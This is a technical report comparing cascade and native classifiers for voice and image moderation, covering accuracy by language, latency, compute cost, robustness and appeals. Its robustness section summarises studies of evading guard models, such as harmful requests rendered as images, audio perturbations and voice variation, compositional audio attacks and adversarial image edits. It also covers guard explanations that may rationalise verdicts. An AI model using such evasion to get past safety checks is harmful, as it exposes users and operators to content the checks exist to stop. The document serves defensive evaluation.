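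| Language | Version 2 precision | Version 2 recall | Version 3 precision | Version 3 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63.9% | 58.2% | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| Spanish | 76.1% | 63.2% | 68.7% | 59.7% |
| German | 69.9% | 74.1% | 66.5% | 67.4% |
| French | 70.3% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 61.8% |
| Portuguese | 85.4% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 51.0% |
| Italian | 86.6% | 52.4% | 77.3% | 49.9% |
| Korean | 78.0% | 64.6% | 75.1% | 59.4% |
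| Japanese | 56.7% | 57.7% | 58.3% | 49.5% |

Version 3 appears to have lower recall in every language except English. This is hard to square with Roblox's report that recall rose by 14% across these eight languages, weighted by use. The likely explanation is that Roblox changed the test clips. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision gives the share of violations in a test set:

p/(1 − p) = (f/r) × precision/(1 − precision).

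With f at 1%, violations made up about 9% of the Portuguese test set for version 2 but only 3% for version 3. Roblox therefore can't have used the same clips and labels for both, and the lower recall doesn't show that the classifier got worse.

Differences between languages within version 3 are much larger. Roblox reports a recall of 75.2% for Polish and 69.6% for Thai, but only about 30% for Arabic, Czech, Greek and Hungarian. A Czech-speaking target of abuse gets far less protection than a Polish-speaking one. Some of this difference may again come from the test clips, since violations made up about 20% of the Polish set and 6% of the Czech set by the same formula. Roblox has not published how much training audio it used for each language, so it is unclear whether a shortage of data explains the weak results. Training in one language can also help in others. When Kang and colleagues trained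 their text classifier only on English, it improved in every language they tested, though most in English.

Roblox does not report results by accent, dialect or age, although many of its users are children. Its 1% false positive rate is an average over everyone who speaks a language. If a tenth of the harmless English clips came from speakers with a false positive rate of 3%, the rate for everyone else could be about 0.8% and the average would still be 1%.

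Native classifiers may well work better for some accents than others. Roblox's classifier may have learned transcription errors for some accents from its machine-made labels. Native classifiers often build on speech encoders, and Bell and colleagues cite research showing that these encoders have biases related to accent, age and nationality. Amazon's detector did well on harmless speech from many demographic groups, but it uses words as well as sound.

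In a direct comparison, people with many different accents would record the same threats and harmless sentences. Researchers would then run a cascade and a native classifier on the recordings and report recall and false positive rates for each group. None of these studies makes this comparison. Unequal errors are much better documented for speech recognition than for native classifiers, but this is partly because researchers have been measuring word error rates by group for years.

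## Delay and computing cost

Even a correct verdict can arrive too late to prevent harm, or cost too much to compute for every conversation. The delay between the moment someone speaks and the moment the service acts has five parts:

delay = waiting + conversion + classification + network + action.

The total delay has five parts. The software first waits to collect enough speech to judge. A cascade then converts the speech to text, a step that a native classifier skips. Classification produces the verdict. Sending the audio to a server and the result back adds network time. Finally, the service acts, which takes milliseconds if it mutes a player automatically and perhaps hours if a moderator has to listen first. Comparisons between cascades and native classifiers usually cover only conversion and classification, which may be a small part of the total.

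### How fast a check has to be

A service that checks for harmful content before delivery delays every message, including the harmless ones, by the full time the check takes. Few people would mind an extra second when uploading a meme, but conversation moves faster than that. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, cite research on ten languages in which the most common gap between speakers was 0 to 200 milliseconds (ms). To block threats in live voice chat, a platform would have to hold back everyone's speech until the check finished.

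Voice assistants respond more slowly than people, which leaves more time for a moderation check. Popoca Moran and colleagues played the same recorded lines to three voice agents and measured how long a listener would wait for a reply. The median wait was between 2.4 and 3.1 seconds. GPT-Live had the shortest wait, of which the audio's round trip through OpenAI's service took about 1.4 seconds. A 100 ms check would add only about 4% to GPT-Live's total wait. The other two agents' software reported delays 9% and 22% shorter than the listener's actual wait, so an operator should not rely on a vendor's figure alone.

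If a service interrupts speech instead of holding it back until it has been checked, the delay determines how much the listener hears. At 150 words a minute, each extra second lets through two or three more words. That may be acceptable for a long tirade or an assistant's spoken reply. But the listener will hear all of a short threat such as "I know where you live" before either design can classify the whole sentence.

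Roblox mainly uses its classifier to warn users after they have spoken, so a ten-second delay hardly matters. Computing cost matters more, because the service has to check every conversation.

### Roblox's 15-second window

Roblox published the processing times of the three models it tried. The last column below adds the longest time that the software might have to listen first:

| Model | Processing per second of audio | Processing for 15 seconds | Longest delay, before network and action |
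|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned WavLM | 102 ms | 1.53 s | 16.53 s |
| Smaller model trained from scratch | 83 ms | 1.25 s | 16.25 s |
| Distilled model | 50 ms | 0.75 s | 15.75 s |

The distilled model takes half as long as the first one, but this shortens the longest delay by less than 5%. With a 5-second window, even the slowest model would return a result within about 5.5 seconds, so window size can affect the delay more than the choice of model. The typical delay should be well below these maximums, because they apply to words at the start of the window and many clips are shorter than 15 seconds.

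However, a shorter window gives the classifier less context. If a window ends after "live" in "I know where you live, so I'll pick you up at eight", the classifier receives what sounds like a threat.

A streaming model can avoid some of the wait by making an early decision and then updating it. *Phoenix-VAD* (2025), which uses this approach to detect when someone has finished speaking, reports a first decision after 460 ms, compared with 3,284 ms for a cascade that waits for a three-second utterance to end. About 95% of that difference comes from waiting less, and the rest from faster processing. But the first decision uses only 320 ms of sound, roughly one word, which would rarely be enough to recognise a threat.

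Processing time also determines how many machines a platform needs. Roblox's classifier handles more than 2,000 requests a second at peak hours. If every request were a full 15-second clip, and each copy of the model processed one clip at a time, Roblox would need about 3,060 copies of the slowest model or 1,500 of the fastest. The real number should be lower because most clips are shorter. Roblox runs the classifier on ordinary processors (CPUs). Storing parts of the model at lower numerical precision made it more than 25% faster, and changing how the software extracts features from the audio made it more than 40% faster. Discarding clips without speech cut the workload by about 10%.

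OpenAI charges $0.017 a minute for live transcription, or $17,000 per million minutes, and Roblox carries millions of minutes of speech a day. A company that ran an open model on its own machines would probably pay much less.

### A verdict before the transcript

VoiceSHIELD, the detector of spoken attacks built on Whisper's encoder, doesn't have to wait for a transcript. It can return a verdict while Whisper's decoder, the part that writes the text, is still working. Ranjan and colleagues, who released it in March 2026, measured these times:

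| Hardware | Verdict alone | Verdict and transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Fast graphics processor (RTX 4090) | 45–60 ms | 180–220 ms |
| Mid-range graphics processor (RTX A4000) | 90–120 ms | 280–350 ms |
| Laptop processor (Apple M2 Pro) | 250–300 ms | 600–700 ms |

The VoiceSHIELD paper estimates that a cascade takes 250 to 320 ms, but it gives no timing for one from the same test and does not specify the hardware. The estimate includes 180 to 220 ms for transcription, which matches VoiceSHIELD's time with a transcript on the fast processor. Adding the paper's 50 to 100 ms for text moderation to VoiceSHIELD's time with a transcript on the mid-range processor would give 330 to 450 ms. Classifying speech directly may therefore save more time on equal hardware than the paper suggests, but most of that saving disappears if the operator wants to read the transcript before acting.

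The timings start with a finished clip, so they exclude the wait for the speaker to stop. Because VoiceSHIELD pads every clip to 30 seconds, a two-second clip takes about as much computing as a 30-second one. The average clip in its dataset lasted 8 seconds, so nearly three quarters of a typical input is padding.

In the main test, VoiceSHIELD caught 293 of 300 malicious clips and wrongly flagged one of 647 harmless ones. Voice actors recorded all the clips in studios, so accuracy could be considerably lower on a phone line or in a noisy room. Four of the seven missed clips had significant background noise.

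Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AudioJev*, timed both designs on the same recordings and hardware. Their 100 questions covered speech, music and other sounds, but not safety. The cascade used Whisper large-v3 and a small text model:

| Time per question | Native model | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 62 ms | 1,207 ms |
| Median | 60 ms | 557 ms |
| 95th percentile | 85 ms | 7,248 ms |

Transcription took 1,178 of the cascade's 1,207 ms. If an assistant held every request until the check finished, one request in 20 would wait more than seven seconds, which would be a serious problem. Some of these delays may have occurred because Whisper tends to generate text when nobody is speaking. A smaller speech recognition model would probably be faster.

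How much faster a native model is than a cascade depends on the model's size. *End-to-End Voice Intent Recognition for Spontaneous Human-Drone Interaction with Naive Users* (2026) reports 7 to 14 ms for small native classifiers of drone commands and 202 ms for a cascade. In tests by Choi and colleagues, audio models of 3 and 7 billion parameters took only 18% and 20% less time than cascades of similar size. AudioGuard, which includes a transcription step, was faster than Gemini 3 in tests by Kang and colleagues. A native guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict also loses much of its speed advantage, because it has to generate text too.

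A service can limit its costs by running a small native classifier on everything and transcribing only the clips it flags. If n is the native model's time per clip, c the cascade's and q the share of clips flagged, the average is

n + q × c.

In the first section's example, the classifier flagged 1,590 of 100,000 clips. With the times from Lv and colleagues, the average processing time would be 62 + 0.0159 × 1,207, or about 81 ms per clip. As with ToxMod's first stage, though, clips that the classifier misses never reach the later check.

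### Reusing the assistant's own computation

An assistant has to process a request before it can answer, and a guard can reuse that work. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *MULTIGUARD*, describe a detector that does this. Their preprint calls it *OmniGuard*, but it is unrelated to the guard of that name in earlier sections. They built it as follows:

1. They gave a model pairs with the same meaning, such as a recording and its transcript, and collected the embeddings from each of the model's layers.
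2. They scored each layer by the average similarity of matching pairs minus the average similarity of mismatched pairs.
3. They chose the layer with the highest score, which represents meaning in the most similar way across media. For audio, this was layer 21 of 32 in a model called LLaMA-Omni.
4. They averaged that layer's embeddings over the whole input and trained a small neural network to classify the result as harmful or harmless.

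The detector took 0.04 seconds on a set of harmful text prompts, and the fastest competing guard took 4.85 seconds, about 120 times as long. These are probably totals for all 520 prompts, because Llama Guard 3 took 87 seconds, which would be implausibly slow for one prompt. If so, the fastest competing guard needed only about 9 ms per prompt, and a user would not notice the difference. The reduction in computing matters more, because the operator no longer has to run a second large model.

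Verma and colleagues did not time the detector on audio or images. The small network should be about as fast on those if the main model is already running. A gaming platform without an assistant would have to run an 8-billion-parameter model just to get the embeddings, which would eliminate the saving. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it.

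On nine sets of spoken prompts, accuracy ranged from 82% to 99%. Several of these sets contain only harmful prompts, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100% on them. The lowest score came from a set that also includes harmless comments. Much of the speech in both training and testing was synthetic, so the results are weak evidence of how well the detector handles tone. Accuracy averaged 95% on images paired with a question and 80% on pictures of disguised text, but the detector caught almost none of the text encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits.

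### When a transcript already exists

Many services already produce transcripts for other reasons, such as captions, call records or a written history of the conversation. For them, the only extra computation in a cascade is the text classifier. In the test by Lv and colleagues, the text model took 29 ms, less than half the native model's 62 ms, so a service that already had the transcript would get a faster answer by classifying the text.

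GPT-Live seems to be such a case, although it processes sound directly. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that ChatGPT's conversation display and parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still need separate messages. A server assembles these from partial transcripts and timing signals outside the live audio path, so a slow task doesn't interrupt the conversation. However, a check that runs there can only stop speech that has already started.

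The transcript of the newest message can still change as more speech arrives. Checking the provisional text is faster than waiting for the final text but less reliable, because the service might act on a transcription mistake. If speech recognition first returns "I know where you leave" and then corrects "leave" to "live", the service has to check the message again.

Streaming transcription helps services that don't already have a transcript. Because the software transcribes while the person is still speaking, most of the conversion time overlaps with the waiting time. A longer delay gives it more context for each word and so reduces errors, as the word error rates in *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) show:

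| Delay behind the speaker | Short English clips | Average of 13 languages |
|---|---|---|
| 240 ms | 9.95% | 10.80% |
| 480 ms | 8.47% | 8.72% |
| 960 ms | 7.94% | 7.70% |
| 2,400 ms | 7.72% | 6.73% |
| Whisper, with the whole recording | 8.39% | 8.23% |

With a delay of about half a second, the streaming model is nearly as accurate as Whisper. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between delay and accuracy, with an English word error rate of 13.4% at a 400 ms delay and 11.8% when the model has the whole recording.

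*WhisperPipe* (2026) reports an average of 229 ms between the end of speech and the final text, compared with 1,213 ms for a simpler method that repeatedly processes overlapping chunks. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a text guard that takes 36 ms per check. Together, the two systems would return a verdict about 265 ms after the speaker stops, roughly 150 ms later than VoiceSHIELD on a mid-range processor. These figures come from different tests, but they suggest that streaming can remove most of the cascade's disadvantage in delay. Streaming doesn't remove the computing cost, because the service still has to transcribe everything.

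For an assistant's own replies, the guard can work while the model generates text. *SentGuard* analyses an average reply of 160 tokens (words or parts of words) in 16 chunks. If the model pauses for a check after every chunk, the checks add 16 × 36, or 576 ms. If it generates the next chunk during each check, the added time is

15 × max(0, 36 − t) + 36 ms,

where t is the time in milliseconds that the model takes to generate one chunk. At 50 tokens a second, t is 200 ms, so only the final check adds any time.

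Even the slower method may add barely noticeable delay to speech. Ten tokens take about three seconds to say, and the model can generate and check the next ten in 236 ms, so the listener would notice only the 36 ms before the first chunk. Some guards are faster. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports 3 to 6 ms per decision. For written replies, OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends waiting for every check before showing text when safety matters most.

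### Images

An image arrives complete, so the software doesn't have to wait for more input. Published timings for image moderation are scarce, but the number of model runs gives a rough idea of how much computing is needed. A captioning model that writes 30 tokens at 50 tokens a second delays the text classifier by 0.6 seconds. The Pro-Cap system from the section on images needs at least seven answers about each picture, though it could generate some of them at the same time.

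A native classifier may also need several runs. ShieldGemma 2 checks one policy at a time, so three policies take three runs, but none of them has to generate a description. With either design, a platform can avoid repeating the computation by storing the verdict for a meme and reusing it for identical copies.

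## Robustness to deliberate evasion

People who want to get harmful content past a moderation system can search for inputs it misclassifies. A classifier that misses 1% of threats would do very well on ordinary traffic but much worse against someone who has found some of the threats it misses and can reuse them. Researchers therefore measure the attack success rate, the share of evasion attempts that succeed on a given test.

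A cascade can fail at conversion, when the transcript garbles or omits the harmful content, or at classification, when the transcript is right but the text classifier passes it. If a is the share of attempts that defeat the conversion and b the share of the rest that defeat the classifier, the share that gets through is

a + (1 − a)b.

If an evasion attempt defeats the conversion to text 10% of the time, and defeats the text classifier in 20% of the remaining cases, it succeeds 28% of the time overall. A classifier that works directly on the audio gives an evader only one step to defeat, but that step has to handle both the words and the sound, so it isn't necessarily safer.

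To succeed, an evasive message must get past the check and still be understood by its target. If a player mumbles "I know where you live" so badly that speech recognition misses it, the victim may not understand it either. Evasion therefore depends on a difference between what the check receives and what the listener or assistant perceives.

If an assistant and its guard model use the same transcript, anything that garbles a request for the guard during transcription also garbles it for the assistant. If the assistant processes sound directly while the guard uses a transcript, the assistant may respond to something the transcript leaves out. A guard that also processes the sound directly prevents this only if it picks up the same content as the assistant. For example, a small encoder trained on clear English speech may not recognise a request in another language, even when the assistant's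 larger audio model does.

### When the guard and the model receive different things

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured an extreme case of this mismatch. They sent 100 harmful requests to an assistant as text, then sent the same words as plain, readable pictures of text:

| Guard | Blocked as text | Blocked as pictures |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (text only) | 100 | 0 |
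| Llama Guard 3 (text only) | 81 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (text and images) | 99 | 99 |

The text-only guards also passed all 200 harmless requests that the researchers sent as pictures. They never received the pictures, only the same neutral sentence each time, which asked the assistant to answer the question in the image.

How much harm this causes depends on the assistant. Pixtral, an open model that often answers such requests, gave harmful replies to 60% of the pictures without a guard, 59% and 61% with the text-only guards, and 2% with the multimodal guard. InternVL3 refused 91 of the 100 requests by itself, so the system looked almost as safe with a text-only guard as with the multimodal one, even though the text-only guard blocked nothing.

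This did not test a cascade, because there was no OCR step. The words were easy to read, so OCR would probably have recovered most of them. But a cascade has the same problem whenever its conversion step omits something the assistant can use.

Conversion can also change how the assistant behaves. Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tried transcribing recordings with Whisper as a defence for Qwen2-Audio. Unsafe replies fell from 42.5% to 3.2% on conversations with harmful content, but rose from 16.7% to 31.1% on a set of disguised and multilingual requests. They probably fell on the first set because the model's safety training works better on text than on sound. They may have risen on the second because the transcripts clarified requests that the model had misheard.

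An audio model can also answer a harmful request even when its internal activations contain enough information to identify the request as harmful. Liao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of six audio models and found that these could often distinguish harmful requests that a model had answered from harmless ones.

Their defence, AEGIS, uses this information by having a small network estimate the risk from one of the assistant's middle layers. If the risk is high, the network activates extra components in later layers that make the assistant more likely to refuse. AEGIS works from the assistant's representation of the recording, so AEGIS and the assistant can't receive different inputs. It cut the average rate of unsafe replies from 17.9% to 0.4%, or to 2.6% on kinds of attack left out of its training, but refusals of harmless requests rose by about 6 percentage points.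 AEGIS needs access to the assistant's internals, and Liao and colleagues did not test it against attackers who know how it works.

The text classifier in a cascade can fail on disguised wording in two ways. It may not understand the wording, or it may understand it and still pass it. More training on verdicts can fix only the second problem. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, looked for both problems in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, using 19 ways of disguising text. After applying strict controls, they could demonstrate the second problem for only one disguise, and for only 7 or 8 prompts in 100. For the hardest disguises, they could not determine with their method whether the classifiers had understood anything.

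Fairoze and colleagues showed theoretically in 2026 that no filter that runs much faster than the model it protects can separate every harmful prompt from every harmless one. An attacker can write a prompt that the model has enough computing power to decipher but the filter does not. Fairoze and colleagues built such prompts and defeated four commercial systems and 14 open guards. The result doesn't show how often ordinary users could do this, but it implies that a small, fast guard of either design gives up some security for its speed.

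### SALMONN-Guard

*Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a native guard for recordings that combine harmful and harmless material. SALMONN-Guard, first released in 2025, examines the speech, the other sounds and any text the user sends with them. The researchers made it by training the general model Qwen2.5-Omni on about 10,000 examples, 8,545 of them harmful.

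Their benchmark, SACRED-Bench, contains three kinds of recording. The accompanying text is always harmless by itself, such as a question about whether a clip is suitable for a child. The table shows the attack success rate on each kind, in percent:

| Recordings | Number | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Pro | SALMONN-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful speech overlapping with harmless speech | 400 | 99.8 | 37.3 | 12.9 |
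| Harmless speech over harmful sounds | 717 | 100 | 88.6 | 5.2 |
| Conversations with harmful content | 1,364 | 87.0 | 63.9 | 14.1 |
| All harmful recordings | 2,481 | 92.8 | 66.8 | 11.3 |

The paper's main table swaps the number of conversations with the number of sound mixtures, but its overall averages are consistent only with the numbers above. The abstract gives SALMONN-Guard's attack success rate as about 20%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

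Every general model in the test received the full sound, and the best of them still failed on two thirds of the recordings, though two human listeners noticed the harmful content in 96% to 100% of a small sample. Qwen2.5-Omni did far worse than SALMONN-Guard, which is the same model with extra training. Models therefore need training on what to look for as well as access to the audio.

SALMONN-Guard raised no false alarms on 400 harmless clips. With a sample of that size, its actual false positive rate could still be about 0.75%, or 750 false flags in 100,000 harmless clips. The harmless clips also seem to have been easy, since Qwen2-Audio wrongly flagged only 1.25% of them despite missing 98% of the harmful recordings. A harder test would include harmless clips that resemble the harmful ones, such as a film scene playing behind a conversation.

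The training and test recordings contain the same kinds of mixture, although the researchers took the harmful topics from different sources. On two older sets of attacks that SALMONN-Guard had not trained on, attacks succeeded against it 0% and 3% of the time. That is encouraging, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also did much better on these sets, where attacks succeeded 13% and 23% of the time.

The main table includes no cascade. A cascade would miss harmful sounds without words, but more than half of the test consists of conversations whose harmful content is in the words. Liao and colleagues got a large drop by transcribing these same conversations, which suggests that a cascade could do well on them. SALMONN-Guard's results show that a trained native guard beats untrained general models, but not that it beats a good text classifier applied to a transcript.

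The numbers also depend on what counts as a successful attack. For the conversations, Yang and colleagues counted every reply except a direct refusal as a success, including confused replies that would help nobody. Only 2.2% of SALMONN-Guard's replies were harmful, against 55.1% of Gemini's. Yang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 96.5% for Qwen2-Audio on these conversations, while Liao and colleagues found only 42.5% of its replies unsafe. The counting rule probably explains much of the difference.

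### Changes to the sound

A native classifier depends on the sound, so changes to the sound can mislead it. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested VoiceSHIELD, the small classifier built on Whisper's encoder, as a guard for ten open audio models. They also tested a written instruction telling each model to be careful. The first five rows give the attack success rate:

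| Kind of request | No defence | VoiceSHIELD | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly manipulative wording | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Harmful request within a story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful request among harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Same request in many voices and styles | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Same recording with many audio effects | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

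VoiceSHIELD stopped almost all of the openly manipulative requests but hardly any of those in varied voices. Its training data may have been too narrow, since voice actors recorded it in studios. Feng and colleagues did not test a cascade, which might have done better because speech recognition would turn many of these versions into the same words. Some versions, however, also changed the language. The written instruction was more effective than VoiceSHIELD overall, but the models then refused almost half of all harmless requests.

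More technical attacks make small changes to the waveform so that a particular model is more likely to answer a harmful request. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026) reports that one such method raised the attack success rate on Qwen2-Audio from 0.8% to 77%. Feng and colleagues note that these changes usually leave the words intact. Speech recognition may therefore still transcribe the harmful request, and a text classifier can block it even when the attack works on the audio model. This is one of the best reasons to put a cascade in front of an assistant that processes sound directly.

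Transcription is not a complete defence, because people can also alter a recording to cause errors in the speech recognition model. A hybrid that checks both the transcript and the audio forces them to find one recording that gets past both checks and still works on the assistant. How much harder this is depends on how often both checks miss the same recordings (see the section on hybrids).

In the Omni-UBench tests by Wang and colleagues, the models and guards caught an average of 91% of ordinary harmful requests in one audio test set but only 60% in a set of deliberately distorted recordings. Recall alone is a poor guide to which guard is best:

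| Model or guard | Distorted harmful recordings caught | Silent clips flagged | Harmless audio with suspicious wording flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MULTIGUARD | 100% | 84% | 59% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni (7B) | 81% | 2% | 47% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 70% | 0% | 7% |
| OmniGuard (7B) | 60% | 0% | 2% |

MULTIGUARD, which reuses an assistant's internal representations, caught every attack but also flagged most of the silent clips. It let through 98% of ordinary spoken questions, so it doesn't flag all audio. It may flag anything unusual, which would be a serious problem for people with bad microphones.

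### Image guards

*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of Meta's image guard on 100 harmful conversations that included an image. The test assumed that the attacker had full access to the guard, which is realistic for a model that anyone can download. With small changes to the image, the guard let through 70% of the harmful prompts, up from 21%.

The guard was much harder to fool when it checked the assistant's reply. Limited changes to the image raised the share of harmful replies it passed from 6% to 22%, and even unlimited changes raised it only to 27%. The guard classifies a reply mainly by its text, which someone who controls only the image can't easily change. Chi and colleagues recommend checking both prompts and replies and adding a text-only check, which would make the system a hybrid. A social network that moderates memes has no reply to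 check, so it can't use the more robust method.

For *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested image classifiers with random noise and with three methods of making small, deliberate changes. They started with images that each classifier had judged correctly. Random noise made almost no difference. Their published averages include the noise test, which makes the classifiers look more robust than they were. Without it, average accuracy was:

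| Classifier | Accuracy after deliberate changes |
|---|---|
| Five older image classifiers | 5–34% |
| Two general vision-language models | 42–65% |
| One of those models after safety training | 89–94% |

Safety training helped even though the researchers hadn't trained the model to resist such changes. But they limited each method to a fixed number of steps, so a longer or better search might have found more failures.

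In one of Omni-UBench's image tests, the harmful request appears as disguised text within a picture. Wang and colleagues found that current guards had an average recall of 43% on this test. MiMo-V2.5 caught 95% of the requests and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 93%, while OmniGuard's larger version caught only 9%. MULTIGUARD again caught everything, but it also flagged 79% of blank images. A cascade would need OCR that can extract the disguised text and a text classifier that can understand it.

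People can also use such changes to cause false alarms. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had full access to four image guards and made them flag harmless pictures in 78% to 84% of attempts.

### Fixed tests and people who adapt

Many of these results come from fixed collections of attacks, which usually contain methods that worked on earlier models. Developers can get excellent scores by training on similar examples, but someone trying to evade the live system can see that a method fails and change it.

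Suppose a test has n harmful items, and V is the set of versions of each item that a person could send. Let g be 1 if the guard catches a version and 0 if it misses it. A fixed test measures the average of g over the versions that its authors happened to choose. Against someone who can try every version, the recall that matters is

(1/n) Σᵢ min g(v(xᵢ)), taking the minimum over all v in V,

where xᵢ is an item and v(xᵢ) is one version of it. An item counts as caught only if the guard catches every version. If a guard catches each version 90% of the time and its misses are independent, it catches all of ten versions only 35% of the time.

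Some requests are hard to get through in any form, so real misses are not independent. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, 7.1% of harmful requests succeeded when a synthetic voice read them out plainly. With 20 independent tries at that rate, 77% would succeed at least once. When the requests were tried in 20 voices and styles, 45.8% did, more than six times the rate for a single plain reading.

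Repeated tries also take longer. Preparing and testing 20 versions took about 75 seconds per request, compared with about 3 seconds for one plain reading. A service can make retrying harder by limiting how often an account can try again after a block, or by sending repeated near-identical attempts to a moderator. Tests that score each recording separately don't measure how much these steps help.

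A fair comparison would run a cascade, a native classifier and a hybrid on the same harmful items, with each set to the same false positive rate. The harmless items would have to include noisy and compressed recordings, because otherwise a detector could score well by flagging any recording with poor sound quality. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* reports that simple detectors separated altered recordings from clean ones well, but did worse when the harmless recordings had ordinary noise or compression.

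The testers would then attack the cascade and the native classifier separately, with the same time, number of tries and knowledge of the system, because reusing recordings made to fool one would favour the other. For a gaming platform, people would also have to listen to the successful recordings to check that a victim could still understand the threat.

For an assistant, the testers would count the guard's blocks, the assistant's own refusals and the harmful replies separately. They would also have to give the guard only what it would receive in use. Zhang and colleagues, who sent requests as pictures of text, found that some published evaluations of disguised requests instead gave the defence the original wording. In their own tests, WildGuard blocked 98 of 100 requests when given the original wording, but 28 to 30 when given only the disguised version.

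## Explaining, appealing and changing decisions

Every moderation system makes some wrong decisions, so people need ways to examine and correct them. Engineers and regulators often call this auditability, but the word covers four different things. In this example, a player has lost voice chat for a week after saying "I know where you live":

| What someone wants | Example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
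| To see what the system judged | Which recording or transcript led to the penalty? | A stored copy of the input |
| To know why it decided | Was it the words, the tone or the car engine? | An explanation that reflects the real cause |
| To contest the decision | Can the player show that it was the offer of a lift? | A notice, the evidence and a reviewer who can reverse the penalty |
| To test the whole system | Does it penalise some accents more than others? | A labelled sample of decisions, including clips that the system passed |

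A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a transcript makes it easy to see what a cascade classified but shows little about why the text classifier flagged it.

### What a transcript offers

Moderators can search transcripts. If players invent a slang term for publishing someone's address, a moderator can find last month's uses of it in seconds. A platform that kept only recordings would have to run a model over all of them again. People also read faster than they speak, so reviewing a transcript takes less time than listening to the recording.

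A moderator can also quote the offending line of the transcript to the player, who may notice a transcription error. If the notice quotes "I know where you live" but the player said "I know where you leave your bike", the player can point out the wrong word. They couldn't do that if they were given only a score.

But a moderator may not notice the same mistake, because speech recognition tends to produce fluent text even when it is wrong. Whisper's invented passage about a "terror knife" reads like something a person might say. A moderator who read only that transcript would probably uphold the penalty, so someone should listen to the recording before deciding an appeal.

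A transcript can also mislead when the verdict comes from a native classifier. VoiceSHIELD, for example, can return its verdict before Whisper finishes the transcript. The platform can still use that transcript as a record of the player's words, but should not present it as the basis of the verdict.

### What a native classifier can show

With a native classifier, the recording is the best evidence because it is what the classifier judged and it includes the speaker's tone. Timestamps show the moderator where to listen, though with Roblox's classifier they may only narrow the search to a 15-second window.

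Category scores can identify the rule that a player may have broken, if the categories are specific enough. A player penalised under the "other" category in Roblox's 2024 classifier would not know which rule to dispute.

Roblox was then exploring a model that would detect selected keywords as well as violations, without transcribing everything. It saw this as an opportunity to "give people context while issuing consequences". The notice could mention a slur as well as the rule against discrimination. This would be less useful for a threat made of ordinary words, because a word like "live" explains almost nothing by itself. The detector could also correctly identify a keyword that had little effect on the verdict.

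For images, software can highlight the regions that affect the score most. One method covers a region r of the picture x and measures how much the score s falls:

Δ(r) = s(x) − s(x without r).

Suppose the meme of the classmate on the wheelie bin scores 0.88. The score falls to 0.21 when the software covers the caption and to 0.17 when it covers the face instead. Both falls are large, so the classifier needed both the caption and the face. The same method works on speech if the software silences one word at a time. It is only a rough guide, because the edit itself may make the picture or recording unusual enough to change the score.

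Users can also add highlights. According to *How Roblox Uses AI to Moderate Content on a Massive Scale*, people can mark the part of a scene they are reporting, and about 15% of eligible reports include such marks. These marks help a moderator understand the complaint, but they don't show what a classifier used.

### Are written explanations the real reasons?

Some guard models also write an explanation, which is easier to understand than a score. But an explanation can be convincing without describing how the model reached its verdict. OmniGuard learned from explanations written by models that already had the correct label, so its training rewarded good justifications whether or not they matched how it reached its own verdicts.

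*SingGuard* reports a similar risk in its own model, a guard for text and images from Ant Group. In its longer mode, the model gives a first verdict, then its reasoning, then a final answer. After ordinary training, the reasoning could rationalise the first verdict. Ant Group therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the final answer and excluded the first word of the response from the update, which left the model freer to revise its first verdict.

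On 2,000 examples with changed rules, the longer mode was right 74.2% of the time and the fast mode 72.0%. Given the scores on each part of the test, the two modes must have answered at least 50 examples differently. The reasoning therefore seems to affect some verdicts, but this doesn't show that the written reasons are the real reasons for them.

A more direct test is to change the evidence that an explanation mentions. If a guard model attributes its verdict to a menacing tone, an engineer could have someone say the same words in a friendly voice. If the model flags both recordings with the same confidence, tone was probably not the reason.

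The longer mode is also slow, taking 7.28 seconds per item compared with 0.43 for the fast mode. Explaining all 100,000 items in the first section's worked example, one at a time, would take 8.4 days. Explaining only the 1,590 flagged items would take 3.2 hours. A hybrid mode averages 0.67 seconds because it stops after a single word, "safe" or "unsafe", when the model is confident. An operator that needs reasons for these one-word verdicts has to request them afterwards, and the reasons given may differ from what produced the verdict.

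### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to services that store content for their users, including small ones. They have to give a user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content or an account because they consider the content illegal or against their terms. The article covers removing or demoting content, stopping payments, and suspending an account or all or part of the service. The statement must contain:

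- the restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies
- the facts behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether the service acted on a report or on its own initiative
- any use of automated means, including to find the content
- the law or term that the content broke, and why
- the ways in which the user can challenge the decision.

The statement must be as precise as reasonably possible and give the user enough information to challenge the decision. The duty does not apply if the service has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive, high-volume advertising.

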